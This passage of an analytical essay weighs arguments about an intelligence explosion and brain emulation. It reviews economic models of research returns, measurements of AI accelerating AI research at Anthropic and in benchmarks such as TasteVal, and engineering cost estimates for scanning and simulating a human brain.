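Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of *r* come from years in which laboratories were also buying far more computing power, and that some software improvements help only in very large models. With fixed hardware, *r* would be smaller than the historical record suggests. Estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, so they undervalue an AI that has ideas no number of mediocre researchers would have.

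Tadepalli builds this last point into a model. The standard equation implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks it can perform). An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave people as the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't perform, while capability gains alone spread the same computing power over more tasks.

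Tadepalli estimates capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, in human working time. If research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's test set, each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. On this measure, the returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The returns for efficiency are barely above it, at 1.07 in the table, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.

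Tadepalli then draws every uncertain input at random from its plausible range, many thousands of times. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support one. More usefully, he finds that nearly half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate of efficiency progress. One source puts that progress at more than threefold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that don't depend on training ever larger models, puts it at about 9 percent a year, which would make *r* only about 0.1. The low figure matters here because Shulman asked what happens when hardware is fixed.

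An em could do every research task that the person it was copied from could, so it would meet the capability condition from the start. Only efficiency would be in doubt, and the figures in the table come from AI software, not emulation software.

Full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion for designed AI either. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that the strength of the feedback loop is the product of how much more research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI capability, and how much more capable AI increases research. They measure capability on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding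 agents arrived, and this figure appears to be rising.

In these models, an acceleration could also stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI is good at speeding up only one. Once that process takes almost no time, speeding it up further barely shortens training. Progress would surge, then slow until AI learned to speed up the other process too.

### Experiments need computers too

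In Shulman's equation, hardware is used only to run researchers. In practice, AI researchers also need computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more computers than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

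Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers depending on what counted as an experiment. In their basic model, labour and computing are substitutes, so plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce computers. Their second model reflects the fact that useful experiments may need to grow as the best AI models get larger. In that model, labour and computing are complements, so a shortage of computers would hold back research.

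Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could ease the bottleneck. Such algorithms have historically reduced the computation that experiments and training runs need, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same machines. Chan and colleagues answer that this doesn't help by itself if useful experiments must grow with the largest models, because the same algorithms make those models effectively larger too. But researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. If small experiments are informative enough, the bottleneck largely disappears, but nobody has the data to tell whether they are.

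Ems would face a similar problem. Hanson imagines engineers trying many shortcuts in the emulation software and checking after each one that the em is still sane. Every trial would use hardware that could have run a researcher, and some faults might appear only after an em had lived and learned for a long time. Shulman's equation leaves out both the hardware used for trials and the time needed to find these faults, so it overstates how quickly ems could improve themselves.

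### One leading project or many

Hanson expected several em projects to finish close together. Emulation would be expensive, but there are probably few ways to do it, so investors would rush to fund rivals as soon as one project succeeded. He found it hard to see how the leader could be "much more than a year ahead". The leader would want to sell ems once they cost less than human workers, even at the risk of leaks. Another project might also build the first cheap em.

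Shulman thought the leader would do better to keep its ems and have them work on making ems cheaper. It could earn money without revealing its method, for example by having fast ems write games and music to sell online. Yudkowsky described this as getting ems wholesale while everyone else pays retail, and said the advantage "snowballs" as cheaper ems make research cheaper.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion about opportunity cost. The real cost of using an em for research is the rent it could have earned elsewhere, which is the same whoever built it. If firms gained so much by supplying themselves, they would merge into huge cooperatives, but conglomerates usually do worse than smaller firms. James Miller, an economist who joined the discussion, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever money it needed.

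Hanson's argument is sound once anyone can rent an em at the market price. Until then, a rival can't hire em researchers, however much it borrows. Shulman similarly said that sole knowledge of a cheap design gives its owner a far higher return on research spending. So the size of the leader's advantage depends mostly on how long it can keep the design secret.

On secrecy, Hanson argued that humans left chimpanzees far behind because useful genes couldn't pass between the species, while farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer, and that copies of one carefully chosen, loyal person would be less likely to leak them. Hanson doubted that the copies would be loyal, since even twins fight. Shulman suggested testing the copies and regularly restoring them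 from old backups, though this would slow the research if the copies lost what they had learned.

Yudkowsky thought the barrier between an AI and humans would be more like the one between species, because a person can't install a better cortical algorithm. Hanson asked why other AIs couldn't install the same algorithm, which is a strong reply if several projects have similar systems. Recent experience with designed AI also supports Hanson. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly released models trail the best closed ones by four months.

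How much a short lead matters depends on *r*. Suppose two projects have equal hardware and keep their secrets, and one starts one unit of time before the other. If *r* is 1.2, the leader is about four times as efficient when the second project starts, and 64 times as efficient three units later. If *r* is 1, the leader stays 2.7 times as efficient. If *r* is 0.8, its advantage falls from 2.1 times to 1.6 times over the same period. Yudkowsky's snowball therefore needs returns above 1, or a leader that keeps acquiring more hardware than its rivals. Shulman expected the leader to acquire more hardware, either by buying it or because a government took over the project and gave it the nation's server farms.

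Even the leaks Hanson describes might come too late if growth were very fast. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, a rival four months behind would lack progress that takes more than three years at today's rate.

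## Measurements of AI doing AI research

Good's loop requires AI to speed up AI research, and since 2025 researchers have tried to measure how much it does. Their results concern four things that are easy to confuse: writing code, choosing experiments, getting more progress from the same computing power, and running the whole loop without people. An AI could write all of a laboratory's code without being able to choose worthwhile experiments. A laboratory could progress twice as fast while people still made every important decision.

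### Writing code

The early evidence was discouraging. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a randomised trial by METR in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and they took 19 percent longer with AI. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, adds that the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

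When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, it had trouble finding participants. It paid $50 an hour and let developers choose their own tasks, but a growing share did not want to do half of their work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably the least willing to take part, so the new estimate is likely too low.

In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) therefore asked people directly. The median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. Respondents put the gain in value a year earlier at 1.3 times. METR's own staff gave lower figures. These estimates should be treated with caution because developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them.

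Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures from its own records. Architect's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?* reports that by May 2026 Claude was responsible for over 80 percent of the code added to the company's shared codebase. Each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

Kwa supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest economic model, producing eight times as much code then multiplies their research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

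This figure hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, which would free most of their time for other things. If code is a good replacement, coding would only need to be about five times as fast, because researchers would spend most of the day on it. Their total output rises by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

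The weak point of Kwa's estimate is that it relies on counting lines of code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, and AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to about 2. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, sometimes for fun. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

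The researchers' own estimates of the gain were larger, with a median of 4 times in a company survey in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if this were true, Anthropic would do equally well with no AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour. The essay calls this equivalence very unlikely.

### Choosing experiments

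Once code takes little effort to produce, a laboratory needs to judge which experiments are worth running on its limited computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding. It used eight open-ended tasks in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code in every attempt. Each attempt could use one high-end graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

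Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts tried each task, with the same coding agent and computing budget. They were paid to read up on the field first, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The AI systems then had to match the best human attempt at each task.

The main score is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a given result and the AI needs 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among the leading models released since 2023, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

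The quality of the final result has improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no clear sign of speeding up. So the recent surge is mostly in how quickly the models reach a good result.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI submissions and found no component that was new to the scientific literature. They also found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The human experts invented nothing new in these tasks either, so the test can't show whether people would be more inventive if they had months to work on a problem. The best experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. They first measured how much results varied from run to run, while the model rarely repeated an experiment.

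TasteVal also gives a little evidence on whether extra thought can replace extra experiments, the question on which Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used computing 1.38 times as efficiently, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. And since every task fits on one processor, the results don't cover the case where useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

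The tasks are also unusual in that each has a fast and reliable score. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, TasteVal overstates how good AI is at research in general.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested something close to this by hiding the scoring method on four of the tasks.

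| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Both models lost at least half their efficiency when the score was hidden. But the newer model's multiplier was eight times the older one's with the score visible and about nine times with it hidden, so the models improved about equally fast in both conditions. This is some evidence against a growing gap between the two conditions, though it comes from only four tasks. Even when the score was hidden, each task still had a definite one, and someone else had already chosen the problem.

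AI does worse at judging which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. The test measures agreement with experts' preferences, though, and nobody knows which projects would have turned out best.

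### More progress from the same computing power

Better code and better experiments matter for an intelligence explosion only if they make AI improve faster. Companies also make their models more capable by buying more computers, so anyone measuring this speedup has to separate out the effect of the extra computers.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they relied on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

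According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be read in more than one way.

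The public figures could support a smaller number. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

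Part of the acceleration may come from reasoning models, a new kind of model that people invented, rather than from AI doing research. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because developers had begun to release these models, which improved two to three times as fast as others. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model, so it includes their introduction.

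Anthropic's own estimates rose during the year:

- In April 2026 it put the effect of AI well short of a doubling of its overall pace, and located the gains in engineering rather than research judgment.
- In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.
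- In September its estimate was at least 1.5 times.
- By November it was telling investors that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of progress caused by AI.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

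The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its latest forecasts largely on METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This is about the result of attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4 percent. The 1.7 figure is at least as uncertain as METR's guess about the share due to AI, on which it depends.

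A doubling of overall progress would mean that researchers themselves have sped up far more than twofold, because their work is only one of the inputs. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
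2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' contribution must rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. As researchers use up the easy ideas, they need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough total is ten times.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Anthropic employees informally report about a twelvefold gain, which looks like confirmation, though self-reports have been badly wrong before. Kwa's estimate, based on the amount of code, was only about 2.5 times. It covered the spring and assumed that AI helped only with code, so both estimates could be right if AI became much more useful over the summer. The assumptions also matter a great deal. In the formula Kwa uses, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a gain of only 3.5 times is enough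 to double overall progress.

Even a true doubling would not by itself be an intelligence explosion. Unless the returns to research, *r*, are high enough, a laboratory might get one large speedup from AI and then continue at the new speed. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

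### A loop without people

Nobody has yet measured an AI research loop that runs without people, because no laboratory is known to have one. Forecasters have defined thresholds for this kind of automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say an "Automated Coder" exists when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their later update defines a higher threshold, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ a team of the best human researchers without any AI.

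These definitions are useful because they depend on what a company could do without. A company might have AI write 80 percent of its code and still fail without the people who decide what the code is for. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled also describes people and AI working together, so it doesn't show how fast the AI would progress alone, or whether it would keep going in a useful direction.

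TasteVal leaves out much of what such a loop would require. Its AI researchers work on a problem someone else chose and finish within a few days. They don't have to divide up a large project, notice after six months that it is failing, or decide which abilities a better model should have. Tests of these skills would be slow and hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the skills METR already tests are getting harder to measure as the models improve.

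Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI may automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves, which would limit how quickly it has effects. This argument is strongest for hospitals and courts. It is weaker for AI companies, which can reorganise their own work quickly, have strong reasons to do so, and need no outside permission to use their own models in research.

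### How today's AI compares with the two accounts

In 1994 Hanson expected people to copy a mind before they could design a comparable one. No laboratory has copied a human brain, but trained AI writes most of Anthropic's code and chooses some experiments more efficiently than experts do. This counts heavily against the order Hanson predicted. People still direct the research, so it doesn't strictly refute him, but AI is much closer to doing research without that direction than neuroscience is to producing a working emulation.

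Hanson saw copying brains as the way to build machine intelligence without understanding how intelligence works. Developers found another way by training large networks on text people had written, which gave the networks knowledge and skills without any brain scans. Learning from human writing does not establish how human-like the resulting models are.

Hanson better predicted where an AI's knowledge would come from. In the 2008 debate he said that a capable mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge, and he had hopes for Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights into how minds work, which would let an AI learn most things for itself. Today's models needed a vast amount of human writing, as Hanson's view suggests. But they learned from it through one general method, which also taught them to program and plan experiments,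 and this is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

The cost of building leading AI models also fits Hanson's account better. Yudkowsky took seriously the idea that a small team with the right insight could build the decisive AI on modest hardware. The leading models have instead come from large companies that spend heavily on computers. Several of these companies are close competitors, as Hanson expected of em projects. The models are also much better at some tasks than others, which fits his picture of a sea that floods one task after another.

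The measurements support Yudkowsky on self-improvement. Hanson had asked why a change to the mind doing the improving should speed up future growth when it hadn't obviously done so in the past. If METR is even roughly right, changing who does the research has already sped up progress at one company. But the process involves thousands of human decisions and long training runs, so it looks little like an AI working alone on its source code. The measured effect so far is a factor of about two.

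Hanson and Shulman disagreed about whether the leading project would sell its best workers or keep them for its own research. Anthropic sells access to Claude, but it also uses stronger models internally before releasing them. It removed the most useful evidence from METR's public assessment to avoid helping competitors. Shulman thought a lead would depend on this kind of secrecy.

It isn't yet clear whether such a lead would grow. If Yudkowsky's snowball account is right, Anthropic should be pulling away from its rivals. But METR's main estimate compares Anthropic only with its own past, and the figure of 1.4 comes from analysing Anthropic's models together with those of other developers. Neither number measures how much the rivals have sped up.

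## Engineering estimates of what an emulation needs

No em exists, so nobody can measure one the way METR measures AI models. Engineers can instead estimate what one would require by going through the steps in order: preserving a brain, slicing or expanding it, imaging it, tracing its neurons, fitting a functional model and running the result.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They list eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain, from a chart of mental modules down to quantum mechanics. For most levels, they estimate the computing required by multiplying the number of things a computer would have to track by the calculations each one needs per second. Lower levels require less understanding of how the brain works, but far more computing.

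| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Also proteins | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 10 | Every molecule | 300 trillion | 10⁴³ |

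In an informal poll, the workshop broadly agreed that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. That is a wide range, since level 6 takes ten million times as much computing as level 4. Two participants thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, later told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that the document wasn't really a roadmap. It dealt almost entirely with how to collect data on the brain's structure. It did not explain how to do system identification, which means recording an unknown component's input and output signals and working out the rule that turns one into the other.

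Koene's criticism is a little harsh, because Sandberg and Bostrom do list the problem among the major unresolved issues. Their example of "silent" synapses even makes it look worse. These synapses lack the receptors they need to pass on a signal, yet they look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope. But Koene is right that Sandberg and Bostrom offer no plan for solving the problem. Their estimates of when emulation might become possible depend on the price of computers, as if the model would be ready by then.

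### Imaging a human brain

The 2026 LessWrong essay on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition contains a cost model for the whole process. Many of the detailed calculations were made with an AI model, and the essay describes them as rough. They are still useful because anyone can repeat the arithmetic and see which inputs matter.

The estimate for electron microscopy starts from Zanichelli and colleagues' calculation that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, running day and night, would take about four years to image a mouse brain at a resolution of ten nanometres. A single microscope would take eighty years. This scan is a projection, although the essay describes it as if it had happened. No mouse connectome exists, and the largest piece of mouse brain mapped in this detail is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole.

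A human brain is 2,400 times as large as a mouse brain, so imaging it would take one microscope about 190,000 years. The essay puts the cost at around $100 billion, which is probably too low. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. This gives a total of between $40 billion and $1.3 trillion. The essay's figure fits a microscope that costs about $1 million, but the fastest ones cost several million. Zanichelli and colleagues also report running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, which would put the total between $1.7 trillion and $8.3 trillion.

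Researchers usually say they need a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres to follow neurons and identify synapses. Scanning at 20 nanometres would be much cheaper than at 10, because there are an eighth as many points to image.

Expansion microscopy might be cheaper still. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. If the tissue becomes sixteen times as wide, an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that were previously too small. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, so the method can show the receptors that electron microscopes do not show.

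In 2025 a team took six and a half hours to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with this method. At that speed, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. The essay therefore assumes a faster microscope, ExA-SPIM, which records 56 times as many points per second and reduces the time to 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would take 16,000 of these microscopes, which would cost $4 billion at $250,000 each.

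This $4 billion estimate combines the speed from one experiment with the resolution from another, and nobody has demonstrated both together. The fast microscope resolves about 250 nanometres in tissue expanded fourfold. With sixteenfold expansion it would resolve roughly 60 nanometres, still three times too coarse, and its developers are working on a better lens. The estimate also leaves out chemicals and the wages of the one to two thousand people who would prepare the tissue. If a functional model needs more kinds of protein labels than one pass can show, the microscopes would have to image everything again.

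Expanding the tissue would be easier than the essay suggests. The essay gives the width of an expanded cubic millimetre as 16 centimetres, but the correct figure is 1.6 centimetres, so the laboratory would need about a thousandth of the volume of gel that the author calculates. A whole human brain, expanded sixteenfold in each dimension, would fill about five cubic metres.

### Tracing the neurons

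Images at ten nanometres would take up more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. One estimate of the world's total digital storage in 2025 is 16 zettabytes. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, leaving an amount that large cloud companies could store. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested saving space by tracing each batch of images as it arrived and then deleting it, but nobody could then recheck the images if the software turned out to have missed something.

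The tracing is harder. An axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals, passes through 50,000 slices in a millimetre if each slice is 20 nanometres thick. One mistake can attach the rest of the fibre to the wrong cell. Software now does most of the tracing, but people still have to check it. Experts checking a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient, spent over three and a half hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. They had finished 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells when the researchers released the data.

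At that rate, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Zanichelli and colleagues describe PATHFINDER, a new AI system that reportedly makes proofreading 84 times as fast. Even then, the work would occupy 1.8 million people for a year, so a human connectome requires software that makes almost no mistakes. Since AI has improved quickly at this kind of task, tracing is the step most likely to stop being a problem.

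Researchers could also give every neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can match two distant pieces of the same cell without following the fibre between them. In a test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But the neurons must produce the markers while they are alive, which means using viruses to deliver new genes throughout the brain. The best virus for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

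A short summary of the project behind the 2025 report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), puts the combined cost of preparation, imaging and tracing at about $16,000 per neuron for the first worm connectome in 1986, and projects a fall to about $1 by 2030. Recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion, compared with $86 billion at $1 per neuron.

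### From a map to a working model

According to the same summary, the main barrier to better brain models is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Much of the missing data is about what neurons do, the problem Koene raised.

His solution was to record living brains in great detail. That looks possible for very small animals but not for people. In mice, researchers have recorded up to a million neurons at once, a little over one percent of the brain, but only at two images per second, which is too slow to show individual spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal. In people, a fine probe inserted during surgery has recorded about a hundred neurons at once for ten to twenty minutes. Light scatters in deep tissue, and filling a brain with electrodes would destroy it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that a complete recording of a human brain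 will never be possible.

One proposal is to learn how structure relates to function in small animals. Researchers would record a living animal's brain, map the same brain after death, and look for rules that predict a neuron's behavior from its shape, wiring and proteins. They could then apply those rules to a brain they can only scan. The plan makes sense, but it assumes that the rules carry over from small brains to much larger ones.

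Very different settings of a model can produce the same neural activity, so researchers can't tell them apart just by recording more activity. They also need to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. They can't do this for individual neurons in living humans.

Plasticity rules, or learning rules, are the hardest part of the functional model because they depend on chains of chemical reactions that current models mostly leave out. To find these rules, a laboratory could grow a neuron in a dish, stimulate it, wait a set time, then fix it and examine its chemistry. The examination destroys the neuron, so each neuron provides only one measurement. The essay estimates that each measurement would cost $30 to $100. Nobody knows how many are needed. A million would cost about $100 million, a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and ten billion would cost up to $1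 trillion.

Computer simulation could replace some of these experiments, but it is currently very slow. In one study, one machine in a computing cluster took about ten days to simulate ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which a synapse sits. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more pathways.

The essay argues that learning rules also tolerate less error than the rules for firing. Sleep loss, common drugs and even a single amino acid change in one enzyme can alter how people learn and think, while patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and talk. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an injury leaves the surviving neurons working normally, while a wrong rule would affect every neuron in the model. Drugs such as benzodiazepines, which impair memory, also change how neurons fire from moment to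 moment.

A better reason to worry is that learning errors accumulate. A model neuron that fires slightly too late may cause only a brief error, but if a synapse strengthens slightly too much each time the em learns, the em's memories and habits drift further from the original's every day. An em might pass every test in its first hour and still be unable to do its job a month later.

People's brains probably differ mostly in their wiring and largely share the same learning rules. If so, researchers would only have to work out most of the rules once.

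### Running the model

The essay uses a model in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. The brain has 86 billion neurons and, by the author's count, 170 trillion synapses. Updating all of them ten thousand times a second takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 98 percent of them for the synapses. This would require about 209,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip.

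Most of this work is unnecessary. An average neuron fires only about once a second, so a typical synapse receives no signal in nearly all of the ten thousand steps. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, about 5,000 chips can do the arithmetic, even with long-term learning included.

But storing the state of every synapse in memory requires many more chips, since an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

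| Synapses kept | Memory (petabytes) | H100 chips | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| The weakest removed | 2 | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Most removed | 1 | 12,500 | $25,000 |

The estimate rounds these down to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 chips and uses the middle figure, which gives $40,000 an hour. A simulated body and surroundings would add very little.

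The price of chips is well known, but several other inputs are guesses:

- **Removing synapses.** Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing its weakest connections.
- **The number of synapses.** Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. At the top of that range, an em would need nearly six times as many chips.
- **The level of detail.** The model falls between levels 4 and 5 of the 2008 roadmap. Some workshop participants thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 5, which by the roadmap's figures means about 150 million H100s for one em.

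Speed is also limited. Each step of the program simulates a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds. The neuron calculations take about 11 of those, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculations.

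Five times human speed may already be too fast, because the chips also have to move synapse data in and out of memory. With all of the author's savings, this takes about 20 petabytes a second. In theory, 20,000 chips can move 60 petabytes a second, but the author expects them to reach only 10 to 30 percent of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes, because the program would fetch small pieces of data from scattered places. That would support roughly 1.5 to 4.5 times human speed, and less if neurons fire more than once a second on average.

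The largest simulation so far falls well short of an emulation. It ran 86 billion simplified neurons, with about 48 trillion synapses, on 14,012 older graphics chips. It was 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, and its wiring was based on statistics rather than a scan.

### The price of an hour's work

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. An em running at human speed on 20,000 chips would cost 200 times as much, or $40,000 an hour. If the same chips ran it at five times human speed, each hour's worth of work would cost $8,000, or 40 times the human price.

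In Hanson's account, ems compete with people until wages fall to what an em costs to run. The first ems would cost far more to run than any ordinary worker earns. By the essay's projections, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 of them. But Hanson expected that engineers could fairly easily cut the cost of the first ems by several orders of magnitude. A 200-fold cut would bring it down to the professional's wage, so he could still be right about competition with human workers.

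Competing with AI would be much harder. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the pieces of words in which AI companies measure output. At 2026 prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens, generating it costs three to nine cents. An em that took three hours to write it at human speed would cost $120,000. Reasoning models also produce a lot of text that the user never sees, but even a hundred times as many tokens would cost less than $10.

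The comparison is similar for AI research. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, an AI attempt at a research task cost $282 on average. The same money would run an em for 25 seconds.

The cost of scanning is less of an obstacle, because one scan can supply any number of copies. At $40,000 an hour, running a single em for eleven and a half years would cost as much as the $4 billion scan.

### How the cost could fall

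Simplifying each neuron from five compartments to one would greatly reduce the arithmetic but not the number of chips, which depends on the memory needed for synapses. Using fewer chips would require storing less about each synapse or leaving out more synapses.

Some newer AI chips have 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 7,000 of them could hold the two-petabyte model, though each costs more to rent than an H100. Koene expects that once researchers know which functions a brain uses most, they will be able to design efficient processors for them. Chips that keep memory and computation side by side would suit emulation well, because much of the work is fetching small pieces of data. General improvements in chips would also make AI cheaper, so only hardware that suits brains particularly well would narrow the cost gap between emulation and AI.

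The largest possible saving comes from distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to imitate the em. The essay cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough for everything the brain does, about 600 times less than its own central figure for an em.

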